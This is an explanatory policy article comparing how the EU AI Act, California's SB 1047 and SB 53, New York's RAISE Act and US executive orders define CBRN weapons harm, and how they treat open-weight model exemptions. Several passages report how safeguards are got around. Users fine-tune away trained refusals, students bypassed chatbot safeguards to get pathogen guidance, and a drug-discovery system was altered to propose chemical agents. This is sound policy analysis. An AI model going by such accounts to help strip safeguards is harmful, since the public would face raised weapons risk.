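# Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm criteria and open-source exemptions in AI legislation

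## What is an open-weight model, and what can a law make depend on weapons risk?

Over the past few years, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have written rules for the developers of the most capable AI models. Most of these rules reflect a fear that a model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Lawmakers have also had to decide what to require of developers who publish their models for anyone to download. The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives some of these developers an exemption, but the laws California and New York passed in 2025 do not.

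AI laws mostly don't use weapons capability to decide which open developers get an exemption, even though a published model is harder to keep from a would-be weapon-maker than one that stays on its developer's servers. Understanding why requires some background on what developers publish and how these laws define the models they cover.

### Weights, and who holds them

In practice, a large AI model is a very big file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program for using them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive's text of California's 2025 law on advanced AI, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model.

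The leading American companies have mostly kept their models' weights private. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes how they run their models on their own servers and sell access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send a request and get back an answer without giving the customer the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) gives the recent example of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026.

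In an August 2026 open letter, Microsoft (2026) argued that open weights make advanced AI "more accessible, adaptable, and widely available" and give Americans more control over the technology they depend on. A hospital, for instance, can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient records to an outside company. Legislators who exempt open developers are trying to protect uses like this.

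"Open-source" is a narrower term than "open-weight", although journalists and politicians often use it for any downloadable model. An open-source model is an open-weight model whose licence also meets a stated standard for freedom to use, modify and share it. Meta's Llama 3.2, for example, has public weights, but an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found that it breaks several clauses of the Open Source Definition, the standard that programmers have long used for ordinary software. Meta could fix most of the breaches by rewording its licence, but not its failure to provide source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. Because Meta has not released the training data, outsiders can adjust the finished weights but can't retrain the model from the start.

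The EU AI Act has its own licence test for the open-source exemption, and it generally denies the exemption to developers who charge for the model. But the weapons risk comes with the weights, and a clause restricting commercial use will not deter someone who wants to make a nerve agent. A law that exempts only open-source models can therefore exempt one model but not another with identical capabilities, because their licences differ.

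### Fine-tuning, distillation and training compute

Fine-tuning means training an existing model on additional data. A law firm that downloads a general model and trains it on ten thousand contracts has fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the computing power used in the original training, and it can add abilities or weaken safeguards.

Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one. A start-up might collect half a million worked answers from a leading model and use them to train a model that fits on a laptop. The small model gains some of the large one's ability and costs far less to train.

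Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would need 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

That figure falls just under the EU Act's line of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The California and New York laws use 10<sup>26</sup>, ten times as high, and the choice of line greatly affects how many models a law reaches. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, cites the research group Epoch AI's count of 25 models above the EU's line in February 2025. In late 2025 the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* reported that three models met SB 53's tests for compute and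 company revenue. Both counts are now old, and developers have trained many larger models since.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

When a user asks a model on a company's server how to make a pathogen spread more easily, the request passes through machines that the company controls, so the company can log the conversation and scan it for warning signs. Besides training the model to refuse, it can run a separate filter that blocks the question or the answer. It can also close the user's account and, if the case looks serious, call the police. If it later learns that the model is more dangerous than it had thought, it can change the model or switch it off for everybody.

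Now suppose the same user has downloaded the weights and runs the model privately. The developer cannot monitor requests or filter them on its server, and it has no account to close. The user can delete any filter that came with the download. The developer cannot recall the model either, because withdrawing the file from a website does not delete the copies people already have. The weights still contain the trained refusals, but the user can try to remove them by fine-tuning. A cloud company that hosts the model for its own customers could restore some of this oversight, but that would be the host's decision and would not bind anyone running a private copy.

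*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes that published weights "cannot be meaningfully controlled". That seems right about copies already in circulation, but before publication a developer can still decide what goes into the training data, how thoroughly to test the model and whether to release it at all. A legal duty that applies after publication comes too late to affect those decisions and can do little.

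California's drafters had noticed this. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but only of models and copies "controlled by a developer". The later SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure their *unreleased* weights.

### Four places for a weapons criterion

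A weapons criterion is wording in a law or bill that refers to CBRN weapons and has a legal effect. The effect depends on where the drafters put the wording.

A law can use weapons capability to decide which models it covers at all. Such a law might apply to every model that gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon, whatever the model's size and whoever built it. None of the five regimes in the table below works this way. The closest is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, but it deals with hacking rather than weapons. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". The order shows that a government can select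 models by a dangerous capability.

More commonly, the criterion defines the risk that covered developers must manage. California's SB 53 works this way, and so does New York's RAISE Act. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, repeats California's key definitions almost word for word. In both laws, training compute and revenue determine who must comply. The weapons criterion is part of the definition of "catastrophic risk", which includes expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for that risk and what it does about it. Removing the reference to weapons would change the framework's contents but not which companies must publish one.

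A third possibility is an exemption for open developers that lapses when a model is useful for making weapons. This would link the two subjects most directly. The EU Act comes close. Osborne explains that providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's duties, but lose that exemption once a model is classed as one "with systemic risk". However, models usually enter that category because their training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a model can pass that threshold without being useful for making weapons.

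The White House may have gone further in the other direction by leaving open-weight models out of the voluntary testing framework altogether. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports this exemption, citing three unnamed people. The administration finalised the framework, which followed the June order, in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It had not released the framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions*. Until the framework is released, outsiders can't check whether the exemption has conditions.

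At its strictest, a law can make weapons risk the ground for a ban or for liability. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden a developer to release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and the first such harm listed was mass casualties from a CBRN weapon. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, called the first a liability law and the second a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre. A transparency law requires an open developer that finds its model risky to disclose its assessment and follow its own published framework, whereas under SB 1047 the same finding could have stopped the release.

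### Why weapons capability seldom decides who is exempt

Most of these laws use one test to decide which developers they cover and another to specify which risks those developers must consider. Two hypothetical models show the effect under SB 53. A company with a billion dollars in yearly revenue trains the first using 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and removes every biology and chemistry text from the training data. It must still publish a framework for managing weapons risk. The second model took 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and a small firm then fine-tunes it on virology until it can coach a graduate student through making a dangerous virus. That firm has no obligations under the Act, even if it publishes the model's weights.

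California's legislators knew about this gap. AGORA's copy of SB 53 includes their finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that the state may then need further legislation. They accepted the gap partly to spare small companies. There is also a practical case for counting operations, reflected in their instructions to the state's Department of Technology. When the department recommends updates to the definitions each year, it must consider whether developers can tell before training begins that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

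Training compute is fairly easy to predict and verify, because a company plans its training run in advance and pays for it, which leaves records. Weapons capability is hard to predict or verify, because nobody can measure it until the model exists, the result depends on how hard the testers try, and fine-tuning can change it afterwards. Revenue and training cost are even easier to check than compute, but they are even weaker indicators of what a model can do.

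So compute is a proxy for danger, and its accuracy depends on how closely dangerous abilities track the size of the training run. Distillation and specialised fine-tuning both weaken that link. People can do both freely with open weights, so the compute test is probably least reliable for open-weight models, where an exemption matters most.

The table is current as of December 2026. The California dates come from Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and the New York dates from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, both published by law firms.

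| Regime | Legal status | Coverage test | Open-source exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 1, 2024; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2, 2025 | General-purpose models; extra duties for those with systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Yes, from some duties; none for models with systemic risk |
| California SB 1047 | Legislature passed it in August 2024; governor vetoed it | Over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and over $100 million in training cost, or large-scale fine-tuning of such a model | No |
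| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same as SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | No |
| US federal: Executive Order 14409 | In force since June 2, 2026; testing is voluntary | Classified benchmark of cyber capability | Yes for open-weight models, according to press reports; framework unpublished in mid-October |

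## How do the laws define chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm?

The California and New York texts define weapons harm mostly by its outcome, in which an AI model helps someone with a CBRN weapon and many people die or suffer serious injury. The revoked federal order of 2023 and the EU's documents instead describe a model that makes such weapons easier to obtain, whether or not an attack follows. The difference matters most before release, when a developer can test, imperfectly, whether its model helps novices with weapons-related tasks but can only guess how many people a future attacker would kill.

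### The texts

SB 1047 used the term "critical harm", and AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) gives the full definition. New York's legislators borrowed the term for their first RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). They passed it on June 12, 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* (2025). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), replaced "critical harm" with SB 53's "catastrophic risk".

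Executive Order 14110 defined a kind of model, the "dual-use foundation model", rather than a kind of harm. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, President Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025.

The EU Act's binding definition of "systemic risk" refers to effects on public health, safety and public security but does not name any weapon. *Recital 110*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, mentions CBRN. So does an appendix to the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act.

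| Text | Acts named | Help from the model | Harm required | Link to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon | Model "caused or materially enabled" the harm | "Mass casualties", with no definition | Its creation, storage, use or release of the model caused or materially enabled the harm |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Creation or use | "Caused or materially enabled" | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages | Its use, storage or release of the model, with a further test if another person inflicts the harm |
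| SB 53 and final RAISE Act | Creation or release | "Expert-level assistance" | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Its development, storage, use or deployment of the model would "materially contribute" |
| Order 14110 (revoked) | Design, synthesis, acquisition or use | Substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts | No figure; a "serious risk" to security, the economy or public health | None |
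| EU recital 110 | Development, design, acquisition or use | Lowers barriers to entry | No figure | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Design, development, acquisition, release, distribution or use, of weapons or materials | Significantly lowers barriers for malicious actors, or significantly raises the impact they can achieve | No figure | The risk stems from the signatory's model |

### Which acts and how much help

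The state definitions name fewer acts than the others. If a model advised someone on how to steal radioactive material from a hospital, Order 14110 and both EU texts would plainly cover it, because they mention acquisition. SB 1047 would probably have covered it too if the thief went on to use the material and caused mass casualties, because the model would have materially enabled that use. SB 53 covers only assistance in the "creation or release" of a weapon, so a court would have to decide whether stealing an ingredient is part of creating one.

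None of the state texts defines "weapon" either. The Code's entry covers "attacks or accidents", so it applies if an amateur biologist with no hostile purpose alters a virus and it escapes. It is much less clear whether the virus counts as a weapon under SB 53.

The texts also measure the model's help differently. A model qualified under Order 14110 if it substantially lowered the barrier for non-experts, so the test depended on who received the help. SB 53 instead specifies the quality of the help, which must be "expert-level assistance." The Act does not define that phrase, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for California legislators before the final vote, describes the listed dangers as capabilities that would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed.

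A model can meet one of the two measures without meeting the other. A model that teaches a beginner what every chemistry graduate knows may considerably lower the barrier for non-experts without giving expert-level help. A model that helps a professional virologist solve a difficult problem gives expert-level help but does not help non-experts. The Code covers both cases because it counts greater impact as well as lower barriers.

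Order 14110's definition also addressed safeguards, which matter a great deal for open weights. It included models that "could be easily modified" to perform dangerous tasks well. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes that a model met the definition even if its developer supplied it with technical safeguards against misuse. In an annotated copy of the order published by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre explained this breadth by noting that training a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars, but someone can often modify it for a few hundred and easily train away its refusals.

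Under that wording, a developer could not have escaped the definition by showing that its model refuses weapons questions. SB 1047 reached a similar result by including harm from many modified copies. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention removable safeguards, although its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify. In the EU, recital 110 lists release strategy and the potential to remove guardrails among the influences on systemic risk.

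### How many casualties, and who caused them

A risk counts as catastrophic under SB 53 only if it is foreseeable and material, the developer's conduct materially contributes to it, the model gives expert-level assistance, and the possible harm from a single incident exceeds one of the two figures. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty figure and the weapons assistance as alternatives, but the statute requires both. Expert-level help with a poison that could kill ten people is therefore not a catastrophic risk.

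The dollar threshold matters for weapons that mainly contaminate rather than kill. A radiological device might injure few people but make a port unusable for years, which would count under SB 53 if the property damage exceeded a billion dollars. A fall in a company's share price would not count toward that threshold because the Act excludes lost equity value, as does the final New York law in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

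SB 1047 covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused either mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, but it covered CBRN weapons only if they caused mass casualties. To apply the bill to the contaminated port, the state would have had to rely on its last category, "other grave harms" of comparable severity.

New York's first text set the most demanding causation test. Where another person inflicted the harm, the developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in it. That person's conduct also had to be reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and had to be something that different design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or mitigated. Almost every weapons case involves another person, because someone has to build and use the weapon. "Probable" is a hard standard to meet for a rare event. If a million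 people download a model and one of them makes a nerve agent, the developer might well have foreseen that someone would try, but few people would call the attack a probable result of publication.

The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts this test with SB 53, which has no such qualifiers and so applies more broadly. However, the Forum reverses one of the test's conditions, describing harm that could *not* have been reasonably prevented. The final RAISE Act drops the test but still lets a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

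### Information that is already public

Public-information exclusions address the unfairness of holding a developer responsible for a model that repeats an encyclopaedia. They rest on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do. The expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, comparing models with earlier technologies such as search engines. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53's exclusion was one of several changes that narrowed the bill in response to opponents.

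SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found in sources other than covered models and their derivatives. Derivatives included unmodified copies and some modified ones. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act exclude risk from information that the public can already get in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model.

The choice of comparison source affects whether a developer can cite an open-weight model as a public source. Suppose a small company publishes an open general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, far below California's threshold, and anyone can get certain dangerous advice from it. A much larger company then releases a covered model that gives the same advice. Under SB 1047, the larger company could have cited the small model as a public source, provided that an ordinary person could reasonably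 use it. Under SB 53 it can't, because the small model is also a foundation model, which the Act defines by breadth of training data, generality of output and adaptability to many tasks, with no minimum size.

Under SB 1047, the baseline would have risen every time someone published a more capable model the bill didn't cover, so the least careful open developers could have lowered the standard for everyone else. SB 53 avoids this by always comparing against a world without foundation models. But a developer must then count a risk even when its release adds almost nothing to it because people can already download an equivalent model. SB 1047's rule was more accurate on a strict view of marginal risk, though SB 53's is closer to the comparison with search engines that Newsom's experts had in mind.

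SB 1047's rule was also probably looser than its drafters intended. Its list of derivatives included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy of a covered model that a hobbyist had fine-tuned for a few hundred dollars was neither a covered model nor a derivative, so its answers could have counted as public information.

SB 53's exclusion is also unclear in places. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a public web page, the Act doesn't settle whether the source is the page or the chatbot. Specialised software may also count as a source. The committee describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. Such a narrow system is probably not a foundation model, so a frontier developer might be able to cite a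 similar public tool as a source.

Neither New York's first text nor Order 14110's definition had a public-information exclusion. The EU Code also lacks one, but it lets a signatory compare its model with a "safe reference model". The signatory may treat its own model as similarly safe if it finds no materially different risk scenario, no higher scores on relevant tests and no other sign of materially greater risk. The reference model must either predate the Code or have passed the full assessment, and the signatory must know enough about how it works. An existing AI model therefore doesn't qualify as a baseline simply because it is available.

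### A model that assembles textbook facts

Suppose a user with little training asks a model for help making a chemical weapon, and every fact in the model's answers appears in university textbooks. The model picks those facts out of thousands of pages, puts them in order, adapts them to the user's equipment and explains why an attempt failed. The user then carries out an attack that kills 200 people.

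If the model had only recited a page from one of the books, both California exclusions would apply. It is less clear whether SB 1047's exclusion would cover the tailored guidance, because that depends on what "information" means. The developer could argue that an ordinary person could have found each fact in a library, and the state could reply that nobody could have found the finished guidance there. The clause contains nothing about form, so the developer's argument would have been respectable. It would have been stronger if an open model not covered by the bill gave similar coaching, because then even the finished guidance would have been publicly accessible. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court will settle the point.

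SB 53's phrase "substantially similar form" suggests the opposite reading, since facts scattered across many books are not in the same form as step-by-step coaching. The committee analysis supports this reading by contrasting a search engine, which might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model that can synthesise the information and guide the user in making a pathogen. California courts often consult such analyses when a statute is unclear.

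The developer could still argue that arranging textbook facts is not *expert-level* assistance. That argument is weaker where the model diagnosed the failed attempt, because diagnosing failures is much of what an experienced chemist would contribute. A foreseeable risk of this kind therefore probably counts as catastrophic under SB 53, and a large developer would have to address it in its published framework.

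New York's courts need not follow a California committee's interpretation of the same words. The state's Department of Financial Services could also clarify their meaning. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended Act gives the department broad power to make rules, which California's agency lacks.

Under New York's first text, the developer could have cited the textbooks only as evidence that its model did not materially enable the attack or was not a substantial factor in it. It would also have needed to contest foreseeability, and the phrase "probable consequence" would have given it a strong defence.

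Under Order 14110 and the EU Code, the main issue is whether people get substantially further with the model than without it. If novices have had the textbooks for decades and still could not do the work, a model that enables them to do it has lowered a barrier. Neither text makes an exception for facts already in print. Comparing what people can do with and without the model seems the most sensible way to handle the example, but it requires evidence of what novices can do with books and search engines alone.

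Such evidence is hard to get. The committee cites a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialised training used chatbots for an hour. They got around the safeguards, identified four potential pandemic pathogens and obtained detailed guidance about them, but did not try to make anything. The committee takes this as a sign that language models could lower barriers. However, it does not mention a comparison group working without chatbots, and without one the exercise cannot show how much the chatbots added.

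### Are the terms too vague?

According to DWT, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first RAISE Act in December 2025, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her complaint concerned the obligations in general, not the weapons wording. Project DISCO, a technology-policy blog run by an industry association, criticised the Act's reliance on "vague concepts" of critical harm and argued that developers at the top of the supply chain have a limited ability to predict what others will do with their models.

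The criticism is only partly fair. New York's first text gave exact figures for deaths and damage, but the terms "materially enabled" and "probable consequence" were vague. The amendments replaced both terms but added "expert-level assistance", which is no clearer.

The criticism of vagueness applies more strongly to SB 1047, which did not define "mass casualties." Emergency planners often use the phrase for any event with more injured people than local services can handle, which might be a dozen in a small town and several hundred in Los Angeles. The bill also left unclear whether injuries would have counted or only deaths. The drafters could have set a number, as they did with the $500 million threshold for cyberattacks. Without one, the last category of harms was also unclear, because their severity had to be comparable to that undefined number. Developers had good reason to want a figure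 when deciding whether they could lawfully release a model.

There are reasons to leave out the casualty figure. No test of a model can show whether an attack it assisted would kill 40 people or 60. Developers assessing a pathogen or a nerve agent are thinking about outcomes far above either number, so SB 53's threshold of 50 mainly excludes ordinary poisonings. Given a precise figure, a developer might also argue about casualty estimates instead of addressing the more useful question of whether its model helps at all.

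Vagueness is also less harmful in a disclosure law than in one that can forbid a release. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, so in practice each company decides what "expert-level assistance" means for its own models. The committee presents this as a deliberately light approach that prescribes no particular standard. Companies can adjust their thresholds as testing improves. But two companies could test equally capable models, set different thresholds and both comply, and a company that wants to publish its weights has a reason to set a high one.

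## When does an open model lose its exemption under the EU AI Act, and what must its provider then do?

A published model can lose the EU AI Act's open-source exemption because its licence is too restrictive, its developer profits from access to it, or it is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. In the first two cases, the developer has to write more documentation. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also assess and reduce the danger that it helps someone carry out a CBRN attack, whatever the licence.

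The Act leaves much of this test undefined, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply most of the detail. The guidelines do not bind providers (the Act's term for those who develop models and place them on the EU market), and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission enforces these rules and has committed to following the guidelines' interpretation.

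### Is it a general-purpose model?

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Because generality is hard to measure, the guidelines offer a rule of thumb that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion weights on about 17 trillion tokens takes roughly that much compute, so most well-known open-weight chatbots are far above this threshold.

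The rule has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and neither is one that can only play chess or model the weather. A smaller model can qualify if it is exceptionally versatile. The Commission acknowledges that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for generality and that it will keep looking for better measures.

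The provider must also have placed the model on the EU market. Uploading the weights to a public repository counts, even if the download is free, but the Act requires the supply to be "in the course of a commercial activity". A company that gives away weights to win customers for its other services clearly meets this condition. It is less clear whether a university lab does so by posting weights with a research paper. The guidelines don't resolve this, although a footnote treats small research models from academic groups and non-profits as unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

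### Is the licence free and open?

Under the European Commission's official text of *Article 53*, the licence must allow "access, usage, modification, and distribution". The provider must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. This information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what someone needs to build it into a product. The provider does not have to publish the training data itself.

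The European Commission lists clauses that disqualify a licence:

- limits to research or non-commercial use
- bans on redistribution
- restrictions that apply once a product has more than a certain number of users
- a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses

The guidelines name no licences, but their list is mostly easy to apply to the common ones. Many open-weight developers use the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, which pass. Creative Commons licences that bar commercial use fail. Meta's Llama licence also fails, because it requires any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask Meta for a separate licence. Meta also withheld the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 from people and companies based in the EU, and that restriction alone would probably make those versions fail.

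The licence that Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2 in 2025 is a harder case. It adds one condition to the MIT licence, which is that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name. The guidelines allow a licence to require credit but not to restrict use according to the number of users, and this credit requirement depends partly on the number of users. It is probably acceptable, since nobody has to pay or ask permission.

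A provider can also forbid weapons work in its licence without losing the exemption. The guidelines accept "specific, safety-oriented terms" that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, provided that the terms are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. This seems to conflict with an earlier paragraph, which allows no restrictions on use except those about attribution and sharing on the same terms, but the more specific passage presumably prevails. The guidelines don't require such a clause, so a licence that doesn't mention weapons also qualifies.

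The provider may also check who is downloading the model, as long as it does not unfairly exclude people, for instance by nationality. This gives limited protection against someone trying to make a weapon, because the licence must let everyone who gets the model pass it on, so anyone who passes the check can post a copy for everyone else.

Payment can also disqualify a model. The Commission counts several arrangements as making money from access:

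- charging commercial users while academics use the model free
- making people buy support before they can use the model
- offering the model only on the provider's own site, with a fee or advertisements
- collecting personal data in return for access, unless the provider uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially

Offering optional paid services does not end a model's exemption. For example, a company can publish its weights under Apache 2.0 and sell a premium version with extra tools, so long as the free download remains fully usable.

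### Which duties does the exemption remove?

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt the provider of a qualifying open model from three duties. The provider does not have to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, or supply information to companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it does not have to appoint a representative there. It must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, because published weights reveal little about copyright compliance or training content. It must also cooperate with the authorities.

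| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Other model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, for providers based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
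| Evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks, CBRN included | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model against theft and tampering | No | No | Yes |

The exemption mostly excuses open developers from paperwork. It doesn't remove a duty to consider weapons, because the table shows that no developer has that duty below the systemic-risk line. The Act justifies the exemption partly by the benefits of open models for research and growth, and partly on the grounds that a published model is already transparent.

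The exemption has one indirect effect on weapons oversight. Technical documentation must include the results of the provider's evaluations, so if a small closed developer had tested its model on virology questions, the AI Office could ask to see the results. An exempt open developer doesn't have to keep this documentation, although the office can still request information from it.

### When does a model have systemic risk?

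The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Elsewhere the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. A model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is presumed to have them.

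Providers must count compute from later fine-tuning, as well as the main training run, toward the "cumulative" total. If they train on non-public text generated by another model, they must also count the compute used to generate it, including any text they discarded. Compute used for testing or to train the teacher model used in distillation doesn't count.

These additions can push a model that is near the threshold over it. The earlier example of 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens came to 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Suppose a 400-billion-weight model privately generated a tenth of those tokens. Generating them takes about two operations per weight per token, which adds 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>, or 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and brings the total to 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just over the threshold. The guidelines accept an error of up to 30 percent in such estimates, so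 two engineers working in good faith could place this model on opposite sides of the threshold.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The guidelines expect providers to estimate this before the training run begins. This early warning is valuable for open-weight models because the AI Office should know about a model well before anyone can download it.

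Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider can contest the classification by submitting arguments with its notification that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. The provider bears the burden of proof. It should submit actual or forecast benchmark scores and is strongly advised to describe the model's design and training data. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, and an open-source model would then regain its exemption. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

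This procedure may become more important as training runs grow. In a statement accompanying the AI Office's Code of Practice, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter said they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold, create a quick way to contest the presumption, or consider measures other than compute.

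The standard for high-impact capabilities should also rise as the best models improve, because the European Commission does not treat it as fixed. The provider of an open model could then persuade the Commission that the model is no longer among the most advanced, even though it is better at biology than any model that existed when the Act passed. Accepting that argument may be reasonable if people can already download something equally capable, but much less so if all the better models are closed and their developers filter weapons questions, because the open release would then add a real risk.

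### How can weapons capability affect the classification?

Neither Article 51 nor the designation criteria in Annex XIII mention weapons, so a model doesn't lose the exemption simply because it could help someone make one.

Removing hazardous material from the training data would probably not restore the exemption for a very large open model. The guidelines reject the argument that a provider's mitigations take a model out of the systemic-risk category, and the Code lists filtering training data as an example of a mitigation. The provider could reply that missing knowledge is one of the model's "specific characteristics", which are relevant under Article 52. But the provider would still have to address other systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks, which a model with no knowledge of biology could still pose.

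A model below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP enters the systemic-risk category mainly by designation. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, and how widely people use it. A test showing that novices got much further towards a biological weapon with the model's help would be a capability evaluation.

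Whether such a test would be enough is debatable. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) supports a broad reading. It lists lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons as an example of systemic risk, and adds that some models below the threshold may also pose systemic risks, for instance through their reach or the software that people build around them. However, the Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so a provider could argue that a model that is dangerous in one subject but mediocre in every other is far from the most advanced. Recital 111, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria, which suggests that one alarming score would be strong but not conclusive evidence.

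The criteria about reach also fit open weights poorly. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have it. A company that sells access can count its customers, but someone who downloads the weights from a repository may never register with the provider, and the provider has no record of any further copies.

The Commission could make weapons capability part of the formal test for losing the exemption without reopening the Act itself. It can use delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to add benchmarks and indicators to Article 51 and to update the criteria in Annex XIII, and a CBRN evaluation could be among them. For now the test depends almost entirely on compute, and weapons capability matters only if someone notices it and the Commission chooses to act.

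### What must the provider do about CBRN?

Article 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces in its current form, also requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. The article doesn't mention weapons. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice gives the details.

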